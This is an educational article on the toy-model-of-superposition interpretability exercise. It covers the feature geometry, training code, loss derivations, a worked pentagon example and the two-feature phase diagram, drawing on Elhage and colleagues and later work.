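# Toy Models of Superposition as an Introductory Interpretability Exercise

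## What the exercise is and the ideas it rests on

The toy model of superposition is a very small neural network that newcomers to interpretability build and inspect as a first exercise. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained networks. Superposition means that a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. The exercise comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard.

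A student can do the core of the exercise in one sitting. A few lines of code generate lists of five numbers, most of them zero and the rest random values between 0 and 1. The network is trained to compress each list to two numbers and then reconstruct the original five. Training adjusts ten weights, two for each input, and five offsets called biases. Afterwards the student uses each input's two weights as the coordinates of a point in a plane and draws an arrow to it from the origin.

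The arrangement of the arrows depends on how often the inputs are zero and on their importance, the weight that training gives to errors in rebuilding each input. When the inputs were almost never zero, Elhage and colleagues found two arrows at right angles, one for each of the two most important inputs, while the other three shrank to nothing. When each input was zero 80% of the time, four arrows formed two opposite pairs and the fifth was still missing. At 90%, all five arrows appeared, pointing to the corners of a pentagon, so the model was representing five inputs with two numbers, with some loss of accuracy.

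### Layers, directions and interference

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and a bias, and often applies a simple function to the total. In this exercise the function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The values of all the units in a layer for one input form an activation vector, an arrow in a space with one axis per unit, called the activation space. The network in the exercise is an autoencoder, which means it must reproduce its own input, here after passing it through a narrower layer. That layer has two units, so its activation space is a plane.

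The dot product compares two arrows by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding up the products. For arrows of length 1, it equals 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. To estimate each input, the toy network takes the dot product of the narrow layer's activation vector with that input's arrow, adds a bias and applies a ReLU.

In the toy model, a "feature" is one of the planted inputs. Suppose feature A has the arrow (1, 0) and feature B has the arrow (0.6, 0.8). Both arrows have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. If A is present at strength 1 and B is absent, the activation vector is (1, 0). Reading along A's arrow correctly gives 1, but reading along B's arrow gives 0.6 instead of 0, a false signal called interference.

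Training can reduce the damage in two ways. It can add a bias of −0.6 to each readout, which brings the false reading of B down to zero but also cuts the true reading of A from 1 to 0.4. It can also rotate B's arrow to (−0.6, 0.8), which causes less error. The false reading is then −0.6, which the ReLU turns into zero, and A still reads 1. An error remains only when A and B are present together, because the activation vector is then (0.4, 0.8) and each feature reads 0.4 instead of 1.

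So the error from overlapping arrows depends on how often features occur together. If five independent features are each absent 90% of the time, two or more of them occur together on about 8% of inputs. At 80% the figure is about 26%, and if the features are always present it is 100%. Sparsity reduces the error from overlap but does not eliminate it, even in the pentagon. Neighbouring arrows there are 72 degrees apart, so at length 1 their dot product is about 0.31. A ReLU alone does not remove a positive false reading, so the network needs negative biases as well.

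A plane also has unusually little room for this. A space of n dimensions can have only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues take this fact from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result in geometry. A layer with thousands of units could in principle hold far more features than units, with only slight overlap between any two features.

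### Why polysemantic neurons were a problem in 2022

Some units in real networks respond to one recognisable thing. The image classifier InceptionV1, for example, has neurons that detect curves. If every neuron were like that, one could list everything a network represents by listing its neurons. Elhage and colleagues wanted such a list for safety reasons. They knew of no way to show that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate, and they thought that going through all of its features would be a large step towards one. It might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to test for. They hoped to be able to claim, for example, that no feature for deception takes part in certain computations. They did not expect such features to be absent altogether, since a model that represents the world will presumably represent deception too. This argument comes near the end of *Toy Models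 of Superposition*, but Bau (2024), in the course notes *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, suggests starting with it because the motive for the toy model is hard to see otherwise.

The plan fails when neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In large language models, neurons that respond to a single feature seemed to be the exception.

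A neuron that responds to both cats and cars is weak evidence of superposition, because something much more harmless can produce the same behavior. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes two features whose arrows lie along the axes of two neurons. If both arrows are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the arrows are still at right angles, and rotating them back restores the original arrangement with nothing lost. In that case there are no more features than neurons, and the researcher only has to find the right axes. Under superposition, no rotation can give every feature its own axis, because there are more features than axes. The survey also covers Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found that accidents of the random starting weights can produce polysemantic neurons even in networks wide enough to give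 every feature its own direction.

The pentagon also doesn't clearly show polysemantic neurons, because the narrow layer of the basic toy model applies no activation function to its units. Rotating all five arrows by the same angle leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so the pentagon can come out in any orientation, and neither of the two hidden units has a meaning of its own. Elhage and colleagues say such a layer has no privileged basis, and they mostly reserve the word "neuron" for layers that have one. Adding a ReLU to each hidden unit creates a privileged basis, which distinguishes the individual axes from other directions and encourages features to align with them.

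In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the residual stream (the running vector to which each layer adds its output) has no privileged basis, while the MLP layers, which apply a nonlinear function to each unit, do have one. *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders* (McDougall, 2024), an exercise guide, therefore treats the plain toy model as a stand-in for the residual stream and the version with a hidden ReLU as a stand-in for an MLP layer. The plain model's pentagon shows a student how features share too few dimensions, but the student has to train the hidden-ReLU version to see single neurons that respond to several features.

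### Earlier roots

Very little of this was new in 2022. Researchers who worked on word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector (a list of numbers), had known since 2013 that directions in the space of these vectors can carry meaning. The standard example is that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) showed that the senses of a word with several meanings lie in "linear superposition" within its vector. They recovered approximate vectors for the separate senses by sparse coding, which represents each vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a larger set.

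Compressed sensing is the mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero, which is nearly the toy model's task. Its algorithms are far more powerful than the toy network because they can solve an optimisation problem for each list they recover, whereas the network has only one set of weights and a ReLU. Elhage and colleagues could therefore use limits from compressed sensing as upper bounds on how much superposition their model could achieve. Unlike classical compressed sensing, the toy model learns its own measurements and can neglect unimportant entries to recover the others better.

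Neuroscientists and early neural-network researchers had long argued over local codes, with one neuron per concept, and distributed ones. Bau traces the distributed view in machine learning to the 1987 work of Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, who held that every neuron takes part in encoding many concepts. Elhage and colleagues use a borrowed example to show that "distributed" can mean two different things. The example has sixteen items, one for each combination of four shapes and four colours. A local code uses sixteen neurons, one per item. A second code needs only eight, four for shape and four for colour, because shape and colour vary independently. A third uses four neurons as binary digits, which give sixteen on-off patterns. Both of the shorter codes are distributed, but only the binary code corresponds to superposition, because it has four neurons for eight features (four shapes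 and four colours), and two items shown at once can combine into the pattern of a third item.

Toy Models of Superposition (2022) demonstrated that a network can store features this way. According to the paper, there was no known earlier case where this had been shown beyond doubt. Nobody has the true list of a word's senses, so any decomposition of a word vector remains the analyst's interpretation. In the toy model, the experimenter chose the features and can check the arrows against them.

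### What the toy model assumes and what it tests

In the toy model, the features are whatever the experimenter put in, but defining a feature is much harder outside it. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. If only properties that people understand count, the definition leaves out properties that a network has learned and people don't yet understand. Elhage and colleagues settled loosely on the third definition, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that it was slightly circular.

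The paper then describes four properties that a representation might have, each stricter than the last. The basic toy model assumes some of them.

| Property | Meaning | Status in the basic toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable | The activation vector breaks down into features, and what each one means does not depend on the values of the others | Assumed: the experimenter generates the inputs as separate variables |
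| Linear | Each feature has a direction, and features that occur together add up | Assumed: the narrow layer can only form weighted sums |
| Not in superposition | There are no more features than dimensions | Tested: the outcome depends on training |
| Aligned with neurons | Each feature's direction is the axis of a single neuron | Not testable until the hidden layer has a ReLU |

The narrow layer adds up arrows by construction and could not have stored the inputs in any other way, so the five arrows on the screen are not evidence that networks store features as directions. Elhage and colleagues had other reasons to believe that networks do this, including the word-vector results and the fact that a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step. They accepted that nonlinear codes were possible but guessed that they would be inefficient for networks to use.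 Researchers still dispute whether features in language models are single directions.

The part of the exercise on superposition is a real experiment, because superposition could have failed to appear. The network represents more features than it has hidden dimensions only if it has a final ReLU and the inputs are sparse enough.

Toy Models of Superposition formally defines superposition using WᵀW, the table of dot products between all the arrows, where W is the matrix with the arrows as its columns. There is superposition if WᵀW has no inverse, which is always the case when there are more arrows than dimensions. Taken literally, this definition also includes the network with two good arrows and three of length zero, so one has to apply it only to the features that the network represents. A and B from the numerical example do not count as superposition, even though their readouts interfere,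 because two arrows in a plane give two equations in two unknowns, and anyone who knows the arrows can solve for both strengths exactly. Shi and colleagues use a newer definition, which requires that every feature's direction overlap with that of some other feature and that a single decoder can read every feature back to a stated accuracy. They count features per dimension separately. The condition on reading back matters because drawing a hundred arrows on a plane does not make a hundred values recoverable from two numbers.

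The toy results are solid. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced a good part of them from an early draft, using their own code. But Elhage and colleagues wrote at the outset that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their best evidence that the results would carry over was that the toy model agreed with earlier observations. The later layers of InceptionV1, for example, detect rarer things than the early ones and contain more polysemantic neurons, as the toy model predicts. This is suggestive but well short of proof, because polysemantic neurons can have other causes. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition, and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons, to carry over. They were much less sure of the geometry, including the pentagons, and thought there was a good chance that it was at least partly a quirk of the toy model.

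## Building and training the model

The code for the exercise fits in about twenty lines of Python. It needs a random-number generator, two equations and a loss function, which measures the error that training reduces. Choosing the settings and interpreting the result take more care.

### The data

Each training example is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. The code independently sets each number to zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise draws it uniformly between 0 and 1. The probability that a given feature is active is the density, p = 1 − S.

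Elhage and colleagues built three beliefs about real features into their data: most features are rare, there are more of them than a layer has units, and some matter more than others. They called the uniform distribution of values between 0 and 1 arbitrary and thought an exponential or power-law distribution would have been just as natural. Making the entries independent is a bigger simplification, because real features come in clusters. For example, a page with one French word usually has more.

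With 20 features at a density of 0.001, about 98% of examples are all zeros, and each feature appears about once in a batch of 1,024. Training with small batches is therefore very noisy at low densities.

### The network, the loss and the code

The network has two steps:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the arrow for feature i, so W has n columns. It has m rows, where m, the hidden dimension, is smaller than n. The first equation multiplies each arrow by its feature's value and adds the results, and the second is the readout. A network with 20 features and 5 hidden units has 120 adjustable numbers, made up of 100 weights and 20 biases.

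The second step reuses the first step's weights in transposed form (Wᵀ). Most autoencoders learn a separate matrix for decoding, but Elhage and colleagues tied the two to make clear which hidden direction belongs to each feature. With separate matrices, each feature would have one direction for encoding and another for decoding. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, a blog post about the paper, adds a justification from the ideal case. If all the feature vectors had length 1 and were at right angles to each other, Wᵀ would undo W exactly, so it should come close when they are nearly at right angles. The post acknowledges that this argument ignores the ReLU. A practical benefit of tying the weights is that WᵀW and the biases together describe everything the network does.

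The loss is the squared error on each feature, multiplied by that feature's importance Iᵢ and added up:

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²

In pseudocode, the whole exercise looks like this:

```
W = small random numbers, m rows by n columns
b = n zeros
repeat 10,000 times:
    make a batch of 1,024 examples:
        each x[i] = random number in [0, 1] with probability p, else 0
    h    = W x
    x'   = ReLU(transpose(W) h + b)
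    loss = batch average of  sum over i of  I[i] * (x[i] - x'[i])^2
    change W and b slightly to lower the loss
plot transpose(W) W, and b
```

### The standard run and its linear control

The standard run has 20 features and 5 hidden units, and each feature is 0.7 times as important as the one before. The first has importance 1, the fifth 0.24 and the twentieth about 0.001. The student trains the network from scratch at each of seven densities: 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.03, 0.01, 0.003 and 0.001. *Toy Model of Superposition*, a browser demonstration, has buttons and sliders for the same settings, for anyone who wants to see the result before writing code.

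The control is the same network without the ReLU. If training goes well, it gives each of the five most important features its own direction and drops the other fifteen, whatever the density. This is essentially principal component analysis, the standard way of compressing data into fewer numbers with the least squared error. For each dropped feature, the bias settles at the feature's average value, p/2, which is the best constant guess. The top five features carry 83% of the total importance, so the control's loss is always 17% of that of a network that outputs only averages.

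Elhage and colleagues found that with the ReLU and a density of 1, the network represented only the same five features. At lower densities it represented more. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, initially as antipodal pairs (two arrows pointing in exactly opposite directions), while the most important kept their own dimensions longest. A run four times as large, with 80 features, 20 hidden units and importance falling by a factor of 0.9, gave similar results.

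The control model, which had no final ReLU, was trained on equally sparse data and showed no overlap between features. This is evidence that superposition needs the ReLU as well as sparse inputs.

### Reading the weights

The usual plot shows WᵀW as a grid of coloured squares, with one row and one column per feature. Each diagonal square shows the squared length of one feature's arrow, which is close to 1 if the feature is represented and close to 0 if it is dropped. Each off-diagonal square shows the dot product of two features' arrows. If the square for features 5 and 6 is −1, feature 6 at full strength lowers the readout of feature 5 by 1, before the bias and the ReLU. The linear control produces five bright squares at the top of the diagonal and blanks everywhere else.

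Two summary numbers per feature are easier to read when n is large. One is the length of the arrow, ‖Wᵢ‖. The other measures how much a feature shares its direction with the rest:

overlapᵢ = Σ_{j≠i} (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is the arrow for feature i rescaled to length 1. The overlap is 0 for a feature that has a dimension to itself. When the overlap is 1 or more, the other features together can move the readout as strongly as the feature itself.

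This second number is easy to misread because squaring removes the sign. Each member of an antipodal pair of length 1 has a high overlap of 1, but the pair works perfectly whenever only one member is active. It helps to check the signs in WᵀW before concluding that a feature is badly stored.

### Feature benefit against interference

For the linear model, Elhage and colleagues adapted a formula from earlier work by Saxe and others on networks without nonlinear functions. Up to constants, the loss is

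Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

*Toy Models of Superposition* calls the first sum "feature benefit." It shrinks as each arrow's length approaches 1. The second sum is "interference," and every pair of arrows not at right angles adds to it.

With two equally important features and one hidden unit, each arrow is a single number. The weights (1, 0) drop the second feature and give a loss of 1. The weights (1, −1) represent both features fully, but the features interfere with each other, which raises the loss to 2. Shrinking both weights to about 0.71 in magnitude lowers the loss to 1, the minimum. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves more generally that when features are equally important, a linear model can remove at most one feature's worth of error per hidden dimension, however it arranges the arrows.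 When importance varies, spreading the arrows is worse than keeping only the most important features.

The ReLU changes this calculation. Elhage and colleagues split the loss according to how many features are active in an input. When features are very rare, inputs with none or one active dominate. An empty input adds to the loss only if some bias is positive. If only feature i is active, with strength x, the loss is

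Iᵢ (x − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² x + bᵢ))² + Σ_{j≠i} Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ x + bⱼ)²

The second part is again interference, but now inside a ReLU, so negative overlap adds no loss, as with the rotated arrow for feature B in the earlier example. The weights (1, −1), which had a loss of 2 in the linear model, now have a loss of 0. Positive overlap still needs a negative bias, which also lowers the true reading.

Neel Nanda, in *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, a list of open research problems, separates two kinds of interference between features. In alternating interference, only one of two features is active, and the network has to avoid outputting the other as active too. In simultaneous interference, both are active. If the features are independent and each is active with probability p, the alternating case has probability 2p(1 − p) and the simultaneous case p². At a density of p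 = 0.1, these are 18% and 1% of inputs. Nanda writes that the toy models mostly learn to handle alternating interference and "just break" on the simultaneous kind.

The accuracy of the one-active formula depends on the number of features as well as the density. With 20 features at a density of 0.1, about 61% of inputs have two or more active features, so the formula describes a minority of the data. At a density of 0.01, under 2% of inputs do.

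Functions other than the ReLU can also do this job. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner replaced it with odd powers such as the cube, removed the biases and allowed negative inputs. The cube doesn't zero out negative interference as the ReLU does, but it shrinks small numbers much more than large ones, so an overlap of 0.3 becomes 0.027 while a true reading of 1 stays at 1. They proved that, with sufficiently sparse data and enough features, d hidden units can reduce the error by an amount proportional to d³, compared with d when features don't overlap. Their theorem supports the general explanation, but it covers a closely related model and doesn't prove anything about the ReLU version.

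### A pentagon worked by hand

At most four nonzero vectors can lie in a plane without any two having a positive dot product. The pentagon has five, so some of its dot products must be positive, which makes it a good worked example of how well biases can counteract positive interference.

Space five arrows evenly, 72 degrees apart, with the same length ℓ and the same bias b. Suppose that a single feature at strength 1 should come back as exactly 1, and that its two neighbours should then read exactly 0. The cosine of 72 degrees is 0.309, so the conditions are

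ℓ² + b = 1

0.309 ℓ² + b = 0

Subtracting one equation from the other gives ℓ² = 1/0.691 = 1.447 and b = −0.447, so the arrows are about 1.20 long. The two features on the far side have strongly negative dot products with the active one, so the ReLU sets their outputs to zero. The model therefore exactly reconstructs an input with one feature at 1 and the rest at 0.

If that feature is 0.5, its readout is 1.447 × 0.5 − 0.447 = 0.28, little more than half of the true value. Any value below 0.31 is read out as zero. The bias that removes false readings also subtracts 0.447 from every true one, and the feature's longer vector compensates exactly only when the feature is 1.

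The network does worse when two features are active. If the features are labelled A to E in order around the pentagon, A and C are not neighbours, and their arrows are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.809. When both are set to 1, the readout of A is 1.447 × (1 − 0.809) − 0.447, which is negative, so the ReLU sets it to 0. The same happens to C. B is inactive, but it lies between them and receives interference from both, so it reads 2 × 0.447 − 0.447 = 0.45.

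No better readout could fix this, because the hidden layer holds the same two numbers as it would if B alone were active at 0.618. The arrows for A and C add up to an arrow along B with 0.618 of its length. In sparse data, a single active feature is the more likely explanation, so reporting B is a reasonable guess, though wrong here.

A trained pentagon will not match these numbers, because minimizing the loss does not require perfect recovery at strength 1. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives the exact loss when every input has one active feature and all features matter equally. Its pentagon has arrows of length 1.170 and biases of −0.282. These values let a little interference through but improve readings at low strengths.

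| Active features | Pentagon exact at strength 1 | Pentagon of Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One at 1 | Reads 1.00, all others 0 | Reads 1.09, each neighbour 0.14 |
| One at 0.5 | Reads 0.28 | Reads 0.40 |
| Two neighbours at 1 | Each reads 1.45 | Each reads 1.51 |
| Two non-neighbours at 1 | Both read 0, the one between reads 0.45 | Both read 0, the one between reads 0.56 |

When a single feature is active, the squared error averaged over all its strengths is about 0.032 for the first pentagon and 0.016 for the second, compared with 0.333 for a network that always outputs zero. Both pentagons are therefore far better than dropping the features, as long as two features are rarely active at once.

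Students can check the arrow length ℓ in their own runs against ℓ² = 1 − b, the condition for recovering 1 exactly. Elhage and colleagues give the length as 1/(1 − b), but that formula doesn't fit the bias as it is written here.

### Why the plotted axes mean nothing

That the pentagon can come out in any orientation takes one line to prove. Let O be any rotation of the hidden space, and replace W by OW. A rotation followed by its reverse changes nothing, so OᵀO is the identity and

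(OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW

The outputs depend on the weights only through WᵀW, so they stay the same, and so does the loss. Reflections work too.

Two networks may store the features in the same way even if hidden unit 1 is high for features 2 and 5 in one run and for features 1 and 3 in the next. The lengths of the arrows, the angles between them and the biases are meaningful, so two runs should be compared on those. Elhage and colleagues rotated their solutions into a common position before plotting them together. Only the hidden layer can be rotated freely, because the ReLU acts on each output separately and so ties each output to one feature.

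### Getting a good solution

Models with two hidden units are the easiest to plot, but they are among the hardest to train. Elhage and colleagues found ordinary training much harder in two dimensions than in three. To get clean plots, they trained each model several times and kept the one with the lowest loss.

Chen and colleagues trained networks with six features and two hidden units, and the loss often stayed flat for a long time before dropping suddenly as the arrows rearranged. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that training has finished. They show seven additional runs with such drops, all of which ended in shapes with four or five corners, although a hexagon has a lower loss than a pentagon (0.048 against 0.069).

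Running several copies takes little compute. The first example in *Basic Usage*, the guide to tms_kit, a code library for these models, sets up ten copies of the five-feature network side by side. Choosing the best copy shows which arrangement is best, but showing which arrangement training usually finds requires reporting all the copies. Shi and colleagues make a related point that the published results describe the solutions training reached, which are not necessarily the best ones.

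Because the weights are tied, a training step written by hand must also account for two effects of changing an arrow: the change in its own feature's readout and the change in the false readings it causes in all the others. *Demonstrating Superposition*, a version written from scratch in C, includes only the first effect, though it still produces a pentagon in about ten seconds. In a second run, with 32 features, a less important feature took a place in the arrangement ahead of two more important ones. The write-up presents this as a local minimum, a solution that no small change can improve. That may be right, but the program was not following the true slope of the loss, so the point where it settled may not be a minimum. A library that computes the slopes automatically avoids this uncertainty.

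### Importance and frequency are different settings

Importance and frequency both make a feature more worthwhile to store, but they affect interference differently. In the one-active formula, the benefit of storing feature i grows with pᵢ × Iᵢ, so the two are interchangeable there. In the interference terms, raising a feature's importance increases the loss from false readings *of* that feature, while raising its frequency makes it cause false readings in *other* features more often. A feature can also be important but rare. For example, a floppy-ear detector may be vital to a network that tells dog breeds apart, even if ears rarely appear in the pictures.

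In *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, a student project, Jain (2024) varied feature importance and frequency separately, with eight random starts for each setting. When the important features were also the frequent ones, they tended to get dimensions of their own. When the order of importance stayed the same but the important features were the rare ones, no feature got its own dimension and every represented feature overlapped with others.

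When all features were equally important, Jain unexpectedly found that the network dropped the *most* frequent ones. This seems to contradict *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026), which also used equal importance, on a far larger model, and found that frequent features were more likely to be represented and took up more space.

The two results are probably compatible. Storing a feature, rather than always guessing its average, gains a network at most the feature's variance, which here is p/3 − p²/4 for a feature active with probability p. This rises with p up to two thirds and then falls. A feature that is always active therefore offers no more than one active a third of the time, and it interferes with its neighbours on every input. Guo and colleagues kept to features that were rare on average. If Jain's most frequent features were active most of the time, dropping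 them was reasonable. One commenter on Jain's post suggested something similar, that the biases were already predicting these features well enough.

No run kept all five features, so Jain also wondered whether unequal frequencies always cause some to be lost. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that they don't. With moderately unequal frequencies, their networks still represented every feature once the hidden layer was wide enough, though it had to be wider than with equal frequencies.

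Importance should also stay fixed in any experiment that isn't about importance. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) sets all importances to 1 when mapping how sparsity affects geometry. It also uses a separate schedule in which importance falls by a factor of 0.9. Under that schedule, a network with 32 features, 8 hidden units and a sparsity of 0.95 dropped exactly the ten least important features.

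A student can learn little about a feature from the fact that the model dropped it. In Guo and colleagues' narrower networks, 10,000 features had the same importance and frequency, and nothing else in the data distinguished them, yet they still split into a well-represented group and a group whose vectors had almost zero length.

### Comparing losses across densities

The raw loss falls steeply as the data gets sparser, and it would do so even if the network learned nothing. For a feature of importance 1, a network that always guesses the average has a loss of 0.083 at a density of 1, 0.031 at 0.1 and 0.0003 at 0.001. This 250-fold drop occurs only because sparser data contains less to reconstruct. A plot of loss against sparsity therefore mostly reflects the number of zeros in the data, and doesn't show that superposition made the network more accurate.

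Dividing each loss by the loss from guessing the average at the same density p, (p/3 − p²/4) × ΣIᵢ, makes results comparable across densities. A network that only guesses the average scores 1 on this scale. The linear control in the standard run scores 0.17 at every density, so a ReLU network that scores below 0.17 does better than any linear model of the same size can.

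## Deriving and reproducing the phase diagram

A phase diagram for water shows whether it is ice, liquid or steam at each temperature and pressure. Elhage and colleagues drew a similar diagram for the toy model, with the sparsity of the features on one axis and the relative importance of one feature on the other. The colour at each point shows whether the network drops that feature, stores it in a shared dimension or gives it a dimension of its own. The smallest version has two features and one hidden unit, and a student can derive its boundaries in a few lines of algebra.

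### Three ways to store two features

Feature 1 has importance 1 and feature 2 has importance r. Each is independently active with probability p, and when active, its value is uniform between 0 and 1. We leave out the biases for now. With one hidden unit, each feature's arrow is a single number, and there are three natural choices of weights.

The weights (1, 0) store feature 1 perfectly and always output 0 for feature 2. The average square of a uniform value is 1/3, so the loss is rp/3. The weights (0, 1) do the reverse and give a loss of p/3.

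The weights (1, −1) store both features as an antipodal pair. The hidden unit holds x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are right. If both are active, say at 0.7 and 0.2, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.2, the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller of two uniform values is 1/6, and both features are active with probability p². The expected loss is therefore (1 + r)p²/6.

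The pair beats dropping feature 2 when p < 2r/(1 + r) and beats dropping feature 1 when p < 2/(1 + r), so it wins only where both conditions hold.

| Importance of feature 2 | Cost of dropping feature 2 | Cost of dropping feature 1 | Cost of the pair | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.1 | 0.033p | 0.333p | 0.183p² | Pair below p = 0.18, otherwise drop feature 2 |
| r = 1 | 0.333p | 0.333p | 0.333p² | Pair at every p below 1 |
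| r = 10 | 3.333p | 0.333p | 1.833p² | Pair below p = 0.18, otherwise drop feature 1 |

The blog post *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* derives the same three formulas for this case using a computer algebra library.

Sparsity makes sharing worthwhile because sparse features are rarely active together. Dropping a feature causes an error whenever that feature is active, which happens with probability p. Sharing causes an error only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². At equal importance, the expected loss from sharing is exactly p times the expected loss from dropping, so at a density of 0.01 it is a hundred times smaller.

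The exact boundary also depends on the values that active features take. Shi and colleagues use features that are either 0 or 1, in which case the equal-importance pair has the lower loss only below p = 1/2. When both features equal 1, they cancel completely in the hidden unit and the network loses both, whereas two values drawn uniformly usually cancel only partly.

### What the three candidates leave out

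In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the model without biases for all possible weights, not only three choices of them. He found a fourth arrangement, which he called "confused", that occurs when the data are dense and both features are important. In this arrangement, both weights are close to 1/√2 and have the same sign.

At r = 1, both outputs in this arrangement equal (x₁ + x₂)/2, so they don't distinguish the two features. Each output is off by half the difference between x₁ and x₂, which gives an average loss of p/3 − p²/4. This is always less than the loss from dropping a feature, p/3, and it is less than the pair's loss, p²/3, once p exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. (If the pair's two weights can increase in magnitude together, the crossover moves to about 0.58.) At a density of 1, the three original candidates all have a loss of 1/3,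 while this arrangement has a loss of 1/12.

Mixing the features helps because their values are never negative. A network without biases that stores only feature 1 must output 0 for feature 2, although feature 2 is above 0 on average. Adding a little of x₁ to that output gives a rough estimate of feature 2's average.

A bias does this directly. With a bias of p/2, the loss from dropping feature 2 falls to r(p/3 − p²/4), which at r = 1 equals the loss of the confused arrangement. If the pair's loss is unchanged, then for r up to 1 the pair has a lower loss than dropping feature 2 only when p < 4r/(2 + 5r). This threshold falls slightly at r = 0.1, from 0.18 to 0.16, but at r = 1 it falls from 1 to 4/7.

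That comparison is unfair because the pair can use biases too. At r = 1, if both arrows are shortened to 1/√2 but stay opposite, and both biases are p/2, the loss before the ReLU is again p/3 − p²/4. But some of the outputs are then negative, and the ReLU raises them to zero, which is closer to the true values. So at equal importance, a pair with suitable biases has a lower loss than dropping a feature at every density below 1, as in the simplest calculation. The margin can be tiny, as at a density of 0.65, where the loss is 0.1110 for dropping a feature, 0.1408 for the original pair and 0.1086 for the shortened pair.

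Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that some optimisers apply by default, also moves the boundaries. *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* adds λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss of the model without biases, so the penalty is 2λ for the pair and λ for a single stored feature. The benefit of storing a feature shrinks as p falls but the penalty doesn't, so the network drops the sparsest features first. At r = 1 and λ = 0.05, the pair has the lowest loss only at densities between about 0.18 and 0.82, and below 0.15 the best network stores nothing. Once λ exceeds 1/12, the pair never has the lowest loss, whatever the importance. A student who leaves weight decay on may find that very sparse data *removes* superposition.

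### Reproducing the diagram by training

For the empirical version, Elhage and colleagues varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the density of both from 1 to 0.01. They trained ten networks for each combination, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest.

The colour comes from the same two summary numbers as before, the length of the second feature's arrow and that arrow's overlap with the first feature's arrow. Spacing the importances evenly on a logarithmic scale puts r = 1 in the middle and makes the theoretical diagram symmetric, because replacing r with 1/r only swaps the two features.

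The trained networks reproduce the three regions, but the diagram is blurred around the triple point, where the regions meet (r = 1 and p = 1 in the formulas without biases). McGrath explains that the best weights there change smoothly with density, so lengths and overlaps take intermediate values. Even the ordinary pair changes slightly with density. Without biases and at equal importance, its best squared length is (8 − 5p)/(8 − 6p), which is 1.01 at a density of 0.1 and 1.10 at 0.5.

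Averaging probably adds to the blur. McGrath found that some settings have two minima, and the better one can be much harder to reach from a random start. If some of the nine remaining networks end in one minimum and some in the other, their average matches none of them. Plotting the runs separately shows whether this has happened.

### Three features in two dimensions

The next case adds a third feature and a second hidden unit. Two features have importance 1, and the third has importance r. Elhage and colleagues compared four candidates. With arrows of length 1 and no biases, the costs follow from the calculation above:

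- Dropping the third feature costs rp/3.
- Dropping one of the other two costs p/3.
- Pairing the third feature with one of the others costs (1 + r)p²/6.
- Pairing the other two and giving the third its own dimension costs p²/3.

When r is below 1, the third feature shares a dimension if p < 2r/(1 + r), and otherwise the best solution drops it. When r is above 1, the third feature gets its own dimension and the other two share the remaining one at every density below 1. With two features in one dimension, even a feature ten times as important as the other had to share when the data were sparse. With three features in two dimensions, the most important feature doesn't have to share, because the two less important ones can share instead.

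Elhage and colleagues left out a fifth candidate, in which the three arrows are 120° apart in the plane. On sparse data with equal importances, its loss is about 3p²/8, slightly more than the p²/3 for a pair and a separate feature, so the omission matters little there. In larger models, the shared region contains many such arrangements.

### What "phase change" means here

Along the line r = 0.1, the best of the three original candidates has a second weight of −1 just below p = 0.18 and 0 just above it. The two candidates have equal loss at that point, so the lowest loss is continuous, but its slope halves from 0.067 to 0.033. Physicists call this a first-order transition. Elhage and colleagues use "phase change" for any such discontinuity, even in a model with two features and one hidden unit, whereas the technical term in physics involves the limit of an infinitely large system.

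Some of the sharpness comes from the method, because a choice from a short list can only change abruptly. When McGrath let the weights vary freely, some of the changes became smooth, but the one between the antipodal pair and the confused arrangement still appeared abrupt.

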